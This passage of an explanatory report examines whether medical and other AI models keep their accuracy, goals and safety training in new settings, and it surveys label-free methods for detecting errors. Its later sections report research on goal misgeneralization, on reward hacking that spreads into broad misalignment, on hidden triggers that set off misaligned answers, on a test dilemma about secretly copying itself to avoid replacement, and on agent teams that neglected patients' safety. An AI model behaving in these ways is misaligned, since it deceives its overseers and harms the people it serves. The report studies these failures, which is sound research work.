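The pattern of the failures is more relevant to the clinic. When one of the 12 best models failed within a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, and the models answered it wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts. They answered the other three versions wrongly in 11 of 324. Someone who had tested only those three would have estimated the models' accuracy at about 97%, when it was about 28% on the fourth.

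These failure rates don't carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. People who tried the original question in each family got 90.8% right, a lower score than the best models achieved on the whole set. Still, almost three quarters of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use a general model to read X-rays.

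### Foundation models in other hospitals

Recent medical foundation models have mostly maintained their performance better than Epic's first model did. *Saga* (2026) describes a model for predicting cancer patients' outcomes whose three main scores fell by only 0.026 to 0.030 in medical centres elsewhere. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the AUC of an older type of model fell from 0.794 to 0.717 on outside data. It also cites reviews in which the median drop for clinical models was 10% to 12%.

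A model with a good AUC can still miss many patients. *Foundation model for screening severe mitral regurgitation and severe aortic stenosis* reports AUCs of about 0.9 for two heart-valve diseases at a different hospital. At the chosen thresholds, the model missed 20% of severe cases of one disease and 25% of those of the other.

Average performance is also a poor guide to how a model will do at any single hospital. *nnFoundation* (2026) tested a pretrained model that outlines structures in three-dimensional scans. After further training on a tenth of the labelled cases from each of 25 outside datasets, it scored an average of 0.637 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.595 for a model trained from scratch. The gain of 0.042 had a standard deviation of 0.065 across datasets, so pretraining probably made little difference or even lowered the score on some of them. The problem is worse for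 health records, where *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes substantial drops in performance between institutions as routine.

Small local tests often can't show whether a model works at a given site. *Multi-institutional grading of Barrett's esophagus dysplasia without stain normalization* (2026) found no significant difference in a model's accuracy across four institutions, though accuracy ranged from 71% to 89%. The lowest figure came from only 21 slides and had a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 90%, so the model may have been as accurate there as at the other institutions or wrong nearly half the time.

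### The cost of waiting

People who oppose a strict rule can accept this evidence and still object that it counts only the harm done by models. Patients are also harmed when a useful model goes unused, and no validation study counts them. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median correct warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system. These two figures show why delaying a model for a few months to test it locally isn't obviously the cautious choice. They don't show that the alarm saves lives, since a warning helps only if it tells the staff something new and they act on it.

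Sometimes a model can't be tested locally before it is used. A river without a gauge has no record to check a flood forecast against, and a new disease has no confirmed cases until people have caught it. Where testing is possible, a large hospital can collect the roughly 185 confirmed cases from the earlier calculation in days, but the clinic, at ten a week, would need more than four months. A rule meant to protect people in poorly served places could therefore make them wait longest for useful tools.

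Writing down the costs makes it easier to see where the two sides part. Let p be the probability that the model works at the clinic. Each week, it prevents g missed cases of pneumonia if it works and causes h extra ones if it doesn't. Relying on it at once is better on average if

p · g > (1 − p) · h, which means p > h/(g + h)

Suppose ten people with pneumonia come in each week, and the nurse alone misses three. With a working model she would miss one, so g = 2. With a failing model that she trusts too much she would miss six, so h = 3. The clinic should rely on the model at once only if it is more than 60% likely to work. Suppose instead that there is no nurse, and without the model all ten cases go untreated. Even the failing model would catch four of them, so counting only missed cases, the clinic has no reason to wait. False alarms would still matter, since they mean needless antibiotics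 or long drives for healthy people.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what would happen without the model. Those who insist on testing tend to imagine a competent nurse whom a bad model would mislead, while their opponents imagine a patient with nobody there to provide care.

The two sides also disagree about p. The results for *Saga* suggest that a good model will usually keep most of its skill, while the COVID-19 review is a reason to distrust published scores, but neither provides a figure for the clinic.

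The formula doesn't include the length of the test, because gains and losses both build up week by week. But this assumes that the clinic will keep measuring errors while it relies on the model, and will stop using it if the results are bad. The case against a strict rule depends on both assumptions, and the history of the sepsis alarm gives some reason to doubt them. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations still used the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have checked it and found that it worked well for their patients, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them.

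Relying on a model can also distort later measurements of its accuracy. The 2026 study defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt them to do. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the model look more accurate than it was, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced it. Running the model silently first would have avoided the problem, but they rejected this because the hospitals already depended on the alarms to care for patients.

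## Whether errors can be detected without labels

The clinic gets X-rays every day but only about ten confirmed diagnoses a week. If its staff could work out from the X-rays alone how often the model is wrong, they wouldn't have to wait four months for a local test. If they could also work out which answers are wrong, the nurse could take over those patients, and even a mediocre model would be useful.

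Detecting errors without labels would help people on every side of the dispute. A household might accept Figure's robots, which failed at 44% of their chores, if a robot could predict which chores it would fail and skip them. Those who think transfer depends on similar training data could have a model decline cases that its data didn't include. Developers who train in simulators would learn when the real environment contains something they left out, and a system that trains on its own guesses could discard the wrong ones.

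Detecting errors without labels is most needed where there are many models to choose from. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that many foundation models now exist for chest X-rays, that their performance at a new hospital varies widely, and that nobody can know it beforehand without labels from that hospital.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

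A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer, and its confidence is the highest of these. Averaging the confidence over all the clinic's images gives an estimate of accuracy, but this estimate is often too high because models are often overconfident in new places. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a correction called average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The invented figures below show how it works. Each column is sorted by confidence, so the hospital and clinic patients in a row are unrelated.

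| Confidence at the hospital | Model's answer | Confidence at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | right | 98% |
| 97% | right | 94% |
| 95% | right | 91% |
| 92% | right | 83% |
| 90% | wrong | 76% |
| 85% | right | 69% |
| 80% | right | 66% |
| 72% | right | 61% |
| 65% | right | 58% |
| 55% | wrong | 52% |

1. Count the model's errors on labelled hospital cases that it didn't train on. Here it gets 2 of 10 wrong.
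2. Choose a threshold that the same number of hospital cases fall below. A threshold of 70% works, because only the cases at 65% and 55% are below it.
3. Count how many clinic cases fall below that threshold. Five of the ten do, so the estimated accuracy at the clinic is 50%.

The average confidence at the clinic is 75%, so the simpler method would have given a much rosier estimate.

The method assumes only that the number of cases below the threshold will match the number of errors at the clinic too. The threshold doesn't identify which cases are errors. At the hospital, the case at 65% was right and the one at 90% was wrong. In tests on new photographs of familiar kinds of object, the best version of the method was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. It did much worse when familiar classes had new kinds of members, such as breeds of dog missing from the model's training data, and was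 off by about 11 and 18 points on two tests of this kind.

Garg and colleagues also proved that nobody can determine a model's accuracy in a new place from unlabelled data without assumptions that settle how answers depend on inputs there. In the X-ray example from the first section, suppose shadows appear on 50% of the hospitals' images but only 14% of the clinic's. If only the mix of images has changed, a shadow still means pneumonia 90% of the time. If pneumonia itself has become rarer, a shadow means pneumonia only 32% of the time. A model that called everybody healthy would be wrong about 21% of patients in the first case and 5% in the second, even though the unlabelled images would be the same in both.

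The method is also unsafe for a model adapted by entropy minimization, because this training raises the model's confidence whether or not its answers improve.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another approach is to train several models and count how often they give the same answer, which requires no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a surprising regularity in how agreement changes between the source and the target. For many kinds of shift, one straight line relates the source accuracy of neural networks to their target accuracy:

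Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is a standard statistical function that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. When this holds, the rates at which pairs of networks agree fall on almost the same line. Developers can therefore find a and b from agreement alone, then use them to predict accuracy.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of hospital images and 80% of clinic images, and another pair on 80% and 70%. The line through these points has a ≈ 0.72 and b ≈ −0.08. A model that is correct for 85% of hospital patients should then be correct for roughly 75% of clinic patients. In practice one would use many pairs, though these can be copies of one model saved at different stages of training.

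If the agreement rates don't fall on a line, the accuracies probably don't either, and developers shouldn't trust this method's estimate. On eight shifts where the agreement rates did fall on a line, the average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. They didn't for a collection of cancer tissue images in which the test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data. The error there was 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for average thresholded confidence.

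The check doesn't catch mistakes that all the models share. If every model learned from the hospital's test strips that blue means infected, they will agree almost perfectly at a clinic where blue means healthy. The points will lie on a line, and the predicted accuracy will be close to 100% when the true accuracy is zero.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tried to avoid this problem by combining the classifier's probabilities with those of CLIP, the image-and-caption model from an earlier section. They gave more weight to whichever model was more confident and used the combination in place of the missing labels. Over 18 test sets, their estimates were off by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 8.5 for average thresholded confidence and 12.3 for plain average confidence. But on handwritten digits, their method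 was off by 12 points and plain average confidence by only 2.

Replacing CLIP with random probabilities raised the average error only to 8.1 points. CLIP's knowledge therefore accounts for a fairly small part of the method's accuracy. An outside model can help in principle, but only if it makes different mistakes from the classifier.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection looks at one case at a time and flags inputs unlike those in the training data. Most methods reuse numbers that the classifier already computes. For each answer c, the network produces a raw score z_c, which it turns into a probability:

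p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Three common ways of measuring familiarity are

- **maximum probability**, which is just the confidence, so the detector flags images on which the model is unsure;
- **energy**, which uses log Σ_k exp(z_k), so the detector flags images for which all the raw scores are low;
- **Mahalanobis distance**, which measures how far the network's internal description of the image is from the centre of the nearest class, relative to how much the training images vary in each direction.

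Top probability and energy can give different results. If a model's raw scores are 9 and 6 for one image and 3 and 0 for another, the top probability is 95% for both, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The sum used for energy is about 9.05 for the first image and 3.05 for the second, so an energy detector could flag the second even though both have the same top probability.

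*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can learn, in general, to detect inputs unlike its training data. Learning here means that, given enough training data, the detector comes close to the best one possible, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are and however common they are.

A simple case shows why even this is too much. Suppose a new lung disease produces X-rays identical to those of pneumonia. Let α be the share of these X-rays that come from people with the new disease, and q the share that the detector flags. It makes a mistake whenever it flags pneumonia or lets the new disease through, so its error rate is

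(1 − α) · q + α · (1 − q)

The best detector flags nothing if nobody has the new disease, which requires q near 0, and flags everything if almost everybody has it, which requires q near 1. But the training data are the same in both situations because they contain no cases of the new disease, so the method must use one value of q for both.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection is impossible under fairly mild conditions, such as a detector of limited complexity, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never look identical. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended this to detectors of any complexity. Any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and an image that falls into a gap could come from an ordinary patient whom the sample missed or from someone with a new disease.

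Garov and Chaudhuri also found conditions that make detection possible. If unfamiliar inputs are always at least some minimum distance from familiar ones, the detector can accept whatever is close to a training image and flag the rest. This may be why detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks that mix, say, photographs of animals with pictures of textures. The later paper *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) concludes that different situations need different detectors.

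### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that the usual scores measure whether a model is unsure which of its known answers to give, or whether its internal description of an image is unusual, not whether the image came from a different source than the training data. A classifier doesn't need to learn what makes an aeroplane different from cats and dogs to tell cats from dogs, so it may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence.

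In one experiment, a network was trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's training had never required the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Another experiment tested detectors based on confidence and similar scores on 14 image classifiers. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

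The opposite mistake is also common. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be correct. Models give low-confidence predictions for these photographs, and detectors have trouble telling them apart from images of unknown objects.

Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. To estimate the best detection possible from a network's internal descriptions of images, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a simple detector on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real user wouldn't have. Even with the largest network they tried, trained on internet-scale data, the detector was more than 5 points short of a perfect AUC on a hard test. Training a model to be unsure about a collection of odd images improved most detection scores but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.

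Much of what is unfamiliar at the clinic is harmless. Every image from a portable machine looks different from the hospitals' images, and a good model will read most of them correctly. If a detector flags them all, the nurse gains nothing from having the model. But a villager's old lung scar may look exactly like the pneumonia in the training data, in which case the model would misread it and no detector would flag it.

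### Sets of answers with a stated success rate

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, works with any classifier. It gives a set of possible answers instead of one and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. Statisticians call this frequency the coverage rate, which is unrelated to how well training data cover a new place.

1. Take n labelled cases that the model didn't train on.
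2. Score each by how little probability the model gave to the right answer, s = 1 − p(right answer).
3. Sort the scores. For a coverage rate of 1 − α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it the cut-off.
4. For each new patient, include every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose nine labelled cases have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85, and the clinic wants a coverage rate of 80%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.60, and the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 40%. If the model gives a new patient 55% for pneumonia, 42% for an old scar and 3% for a healthy lung, the set is "pneumonia or old scar". If it gives another patient 90% for pneumonia, the set is just "pneumonia". If no answer reaches 40%, the set is empty, which the clinic could treat as a reason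 to refer the patient.

The guarantee has a short proof. If the new patient comes from the same population as the nine others, their score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces larger sets.

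The rate is an average over all patients, though. If 10% of patients are sick, a rate of 80% could mean that the sets contain the right answer for 85% of the healthy and only 35% of the sick.

### Reweighting the guarantee

The proof fails if the new patients come from a different population. If only the inputs have changed, the guarantee is repairable. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 how to give each labelled hospital case the weight

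w(x) = P_clinic(x) / P_hospital(x)

which is how much more common that kind of patient is at the clinic. The cut-off then becomes the smallest score q that satisfies

(total weight of cases with scores up to q) / (total weight of all cases, including the new one) ≥ 1 − α

At the hospital, 80% of patients are over 60, compared with 30% at the clinic. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95% of older patients and 80% of younger ones. The coverage rate is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% at the hospital but only 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80% = 84.5% at the clinic. Reweighting counts each younger hospital patient 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times and each older one 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times. This raises the cut-off and makes the sets larger, until they contain the right answer for, say, 99% of older patients and 89% of younger ones, which brings the clinic's coverage rate up to 92%.

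The weights come from unlabelled data, so the clinic could estimate them within weeks. But reweighting can't help with a kind of patient that the hospitals never saw, since there are no cases to reweight. Estimating the weights is also much harder for whole images than for two age groups.

Reweighting does not correct for a change in what the inputs mean. At the hospitals, half the images show a shadow. "Pneumonia" is right for 90% of patients with a shadow, and "healthy" is right for 90% of the rest. If the hospitals ask for a coverage rate of at least 85%, the prediction sets contain only "pneumonia" for images with a shadow and only "healthy" for the others, and the true rate is 90%. Shadows are just as common at the clinic with the old scars, so every weight is 1 and the sets stay the same. But only 32% of the clinic's patients with a shadow have pneumonia. If "healthy" is still right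 for 90% of patients without a shadow, the clinic's coverage rate is 0.5 × 32% + 0.5 × 90% = 61%, while the printed guarantee is still 85%.

### Declining to answer

A model can abstain and pass a patient to a person. Developers usually set a minimum confidence below which the model abstains. Raising this minimum reduces the number of answers, and developers hope it also reduces the mistakes among them. The following results are for the ten hospital cases described earlier.

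| Minimum confidence | Cases answered | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| 60% | 9 | 1 (11%) |
| 90% | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| 92% | 4 | 0 (0%) |

Raising the minimum confidence from 60% to 90% increases the error rate, because it removes four correct answers and keeps the confident mistake. Ten cases are too few to draw conclusions from, but the same can happen in large samples if a model is most confident in its wrong answers.

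The best minimum confidence for answering depends on how much harm each outcome does. Suppose a wrong answer does five times as much harm as passing a patient to the nurse unnecessarily. The model should answer only if its chance of being wrong is below one in five, so the minimum confidence is 80%.

This calculation works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Researchers check this by sorting answers into groups by confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with its actual accuracy, and averaging the gaps. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all the raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose that number with labelled data, normally from the source, and it may be wrong for the target. At the clinic with the old scars, the model is 90% confident that a shadow means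 pneumonia. That is above the 80% minimum, so the model would answer, and it would be wrong about 68% of these patients.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a model that predicts a 5% risk for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a nurse decide whom to treat.

### Satellite images and SHRUG-FM

*SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these methods for models that map disasters from satellite images. After a wildfire or flood, rescuers and planners want maps quickly, often of places that the model's training data barely included. SHRUG-FM starts with a foundation model pretrained on images of 250,000 locations and adds a system that uses three kinds of evidence to decide whether to accept each map or pass it to a person.

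The system first compares the place with the pretraining data, using facts such as elevation, land cover and how many pretraining images came from nearby. It then compares the network's internal description of the image with 64 typical descriptions from pretraining. Finally, it runs several versions of the mapping model and measures how much they contradict one another:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

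where H is the entropy from the section on learning after arrival. If two versions both give a pixel a 50% chance of being burned, they agree that the image is unclear, and the disagreement is 0. If one says 99% and the other 1%, the average is also 50%, but the disagreement is about 0.64.

A decision tree with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row combines this evidence, so a user can see why the system rejected a map. For example, the versions may have disagreed and the terrain may have been unusual.

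A map counted as a failure if its F1 score was below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides. The table compares how often accepted maps failed when the system accepted only half of all the maps.

| Task | All maps | Accepted half, SHRUG-FM | Accepted half, disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | 33% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| Floods | 21% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Landslides | 53% | 42.5% | 41.2% |

Abstention clearly helped with fires and floods, but most of the benefit came from disagreement, and the additional evidence made a real difference only for fires. Averaged over all possible settings, the full system did better on all three tasks. However, leaving out the geographical facts sometimes improved its predictions of failures, perhaps because there was too little data to learn which facts matter. The landslide results come from only 68 test images.

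Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues trained the decision tree on labelled maps, for which they knew whether the model had failed. The tree can run its checks on a new flood without labels, but its thresholds reflect past failures in the same collections of data. They recommend readjusting the system regularly with newly labelled cases.

Li, Lu and colleagues describe a weakness in using disagreement between models to detect errors. As models train on more data from the same source, they become more alike and disagree less about inputs from elsewhere. More training can therefore make disagreement a weaker warning sign, even as it improves the models on inputs like their training data.

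A system that abstains too often saves little work. Scan's *Earth Systems Lab 2025* (2026), an account of the project by a company that supplied its computers, reports that only 14.8% of the burn-scar test images met the standard for acceptance. Another 38.8% needed review, and 46.4% were unacceptable. Scan suggests either that the criteria were too strict or that many such models aren't ready for use.

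### Language models and their own mistakes

A general-purpose language model can report how confident it is in an answer, but this also needs checking. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as a model generating incorrect "facts" with high confidence.

There is good evidence that language models contain useful information about their own errors. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This worked well on the kinds of question the models were trained on, but distribution shift also affects error prediction. On new kinds of question, the models could still rank questions by difficulty, but their probabilities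 were less reliable.

Training a language model to be a helpful assistant can damage its calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on a set of exam questions rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after this training. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech blamed part of the problem on scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing with even a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. The researchers proposed telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% sure, and deducting three points for a wrong answer. A guess then has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

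Another method is to ask a model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same, and calculated the entropy across the groups. If three of five answers are "pneumonia" and two are "old scar", the entropy is 0.67, and if all five agree, it is 0. High entropy identified many invented answers without labels, but Farquhar and colleagues note that the method doesn't work for a model that is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained the same error.

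Those experiments used old models, and current models make far fewer mistakes. But current models can still fail repeatedly on one version of a question, as the tests on nearly identical questions in the previous section showed. Asking such a question again would reveal the problem only if the wrong answers differed from one another.

For the clinic, one advantage of a language model over an ordinary classifier is that it can give a reason for doubt. For example, it might generate a warning that a shadow could be an old scar, with a question about whether the patient has had tuberculosis. That would be valuable even if the model's stated probabilities were poor, but it only works if the model has learned that such scars exist and are easy to confuse with pneumonia.

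### Which shifts are visible

How much can be noticed without labels depends mainly on what has changed.

| What has changed | Is it visible in unlabelled data? | Can one estimate the damage without labels? |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | Usually | Yes, if each input means the same as before and the source had enough similar cases |
| How common each answer is | Usually, because the mix of inputs changes too | Yes, if each condition looks the same as before |
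| What the inputs mean | Only if the inputs happen to change as well | No |

Visible changes in the images can be easy to detect without labels. If the clinic expected shadows on 50 of its first 100 images and found 14, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But almost every new hospital's images look different in some way, even with the lungs removed, as in the COVID-19 research described earlier. An alarm sensitive enough to detect any change would therefore go off in almost every new clinic, including those where the model works well.

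Ten confirmed diagnoses would probably be enough to reveal an error that a million unlabelled images can't, even when the model's confidence, its agreement with other models and the images all look normal. Suppose the ten patients are chosen at random from those with shadows. If a shadow still meant pneumonia 90% of the time, the chance that three or fewer of them had it would be about 1 in 100,000. At the clinic with the old scars, the true figure is 32%, so three is the most likely number of pneumonia cases.

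## Whether goals and safety training carry over along with skills

A model that misreads X-rays at the clinic fails because its skill didn't carry over. A system that takes actions can also fail with its skills intact, by using them for something its developers didn't intend. Suppose the hospitals train a software agent to manage pneumonia cases and reward it whenever a patient's file closes. Hospital files close only after a doctor confirms that the patient has recovered, so closing files and curing patients always earn the same reward. At the clinic, any user can close a file. An agent that had learned the goal of closing files would close them all, whether or not the patients had recovered, and a more capable agent would do it faster.

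### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstration of this failure. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Each level has a new layout, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin always sat at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably.

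The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent stays capable in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal.

The training data could not have told the two goals apart. For any attempt τ at a level, let R(τ) be the reward for reaching the coin, and R′(τ) the reward that the agent would have earned if the developers had paid it for reaching the right end. Since the coin is at the right end of every training level,

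R(τ) = R′(τ)

for every attempt, successful or not. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network using only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and these are the same in both cases. A developer who wanted an agent that runs to the wall would therefore have ended up with an identical one. As with the reversed test strips, more data of the same kind wouldn't help. The outcome depended on which goal was easier for the network to learn, and Langosco and colleagues think that moving right was easier than moving to the coin.

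A success rate can hide the problem because the coin is often in the agent's path anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere.

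But developers have to know which goals to separate. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials they counted, although nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered. In a third experiment, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, it usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although doing so gained it nothing.

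### Good behaviour in chat, misbehaviour elsewhere

Developers train language models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, often using example conversations. Companies then run the same models as agents that write code, send messages and operate other software. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned reward hacking, or earning rewards by cheating, in coding environments that the company used for real training. The model then began to misbehave more broadly. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

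Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They built on an earlier finding that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also starts to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it eight ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

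The trigger can be a subject that few testers would think of. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip.

Safety training worked better when it came afterwards. The researchers trained a model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction but far below 25%. Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial, and say such remedies may still be worth using.

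Other results are more encouraging. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model had also trained on synthetic documents, whereas *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It used its tricks in some contexts and sometimes found new ones, but it didn't become more broadly misaligned. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools and found that 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. This shows that safety training can survive further training, but not whether it survives a change of setting.

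Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain why a model may behave differently as an agent than in a typical safety test. Such a test describes a dilemma in a few sentences. For example, the model might read that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then be asked whether it would. An agent in that situation would instead receive a mix of lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about the new version and a list of files, and would have to work out for itself that it could make a copy. It would also act by running commands rather than picking one of two answers. They argue that the same gap affects safety training, though they call the evidence preliminary and the question open.

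### Nine agents build a sepsis alarm

Developers also mostly train and test a model's safety as a single agent dealing with a single user. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one agent with a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, running on the same model. The task was to use 400 labelled records to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

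No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even without any false alarms, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and the experiment tested whether teams chose differently from single agents. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

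With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other four models. A developer therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

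Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and each programmer worked mostly on its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they found it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After statistical adjustment for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points.

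This supports their explanation without proving it. The researchers had another model record the three behaviours from the transcripts, and it had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Giving the agents a group chat or having them review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any part of it. This raised the average score on the sepsis task by 32 points. Assigning the responsibility to one agent was enough to bring back most of the safe behaviour, so the models' safety training had evidently not disappeared in the team. All five models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so other companies' models may behave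 differently.

### When no person can judge the answer

A person can count missed sepsis cases, but for some tasks, labels may be missing because nobody can judge the answer. The clinic's nurse is already unable to judge the model's answer when it reads an X-ray that she can't. A radiologist could check it for her, but nobody could if models become better than every radiologist.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied an analogy to this problem, using a small model to represent the human supervisor and a large model to represent the more capable system. Their method, weak-to-strong training, has four steps.

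1. Train the small model on correct labels.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train the large model on those labels.
4. For comparison, train another copy of the large model on correct labels.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the large model had recovered:

share recovered = (accuracy from step 3 − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy from step 4 − small model's accuracy)

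Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large one is right 75% of the time when trained on the small model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones. The share of the gap recovered is then 15/30, or 50%. Burns and colleagues got roughly this result on standard language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. The large model could surpass the small one because it had learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do. When they also trained it to keep its own confident answers where these differed from the small model's, the share rose to nearly 80%.

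However, ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered only about a tenth of the gap on the task most like real safety training, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

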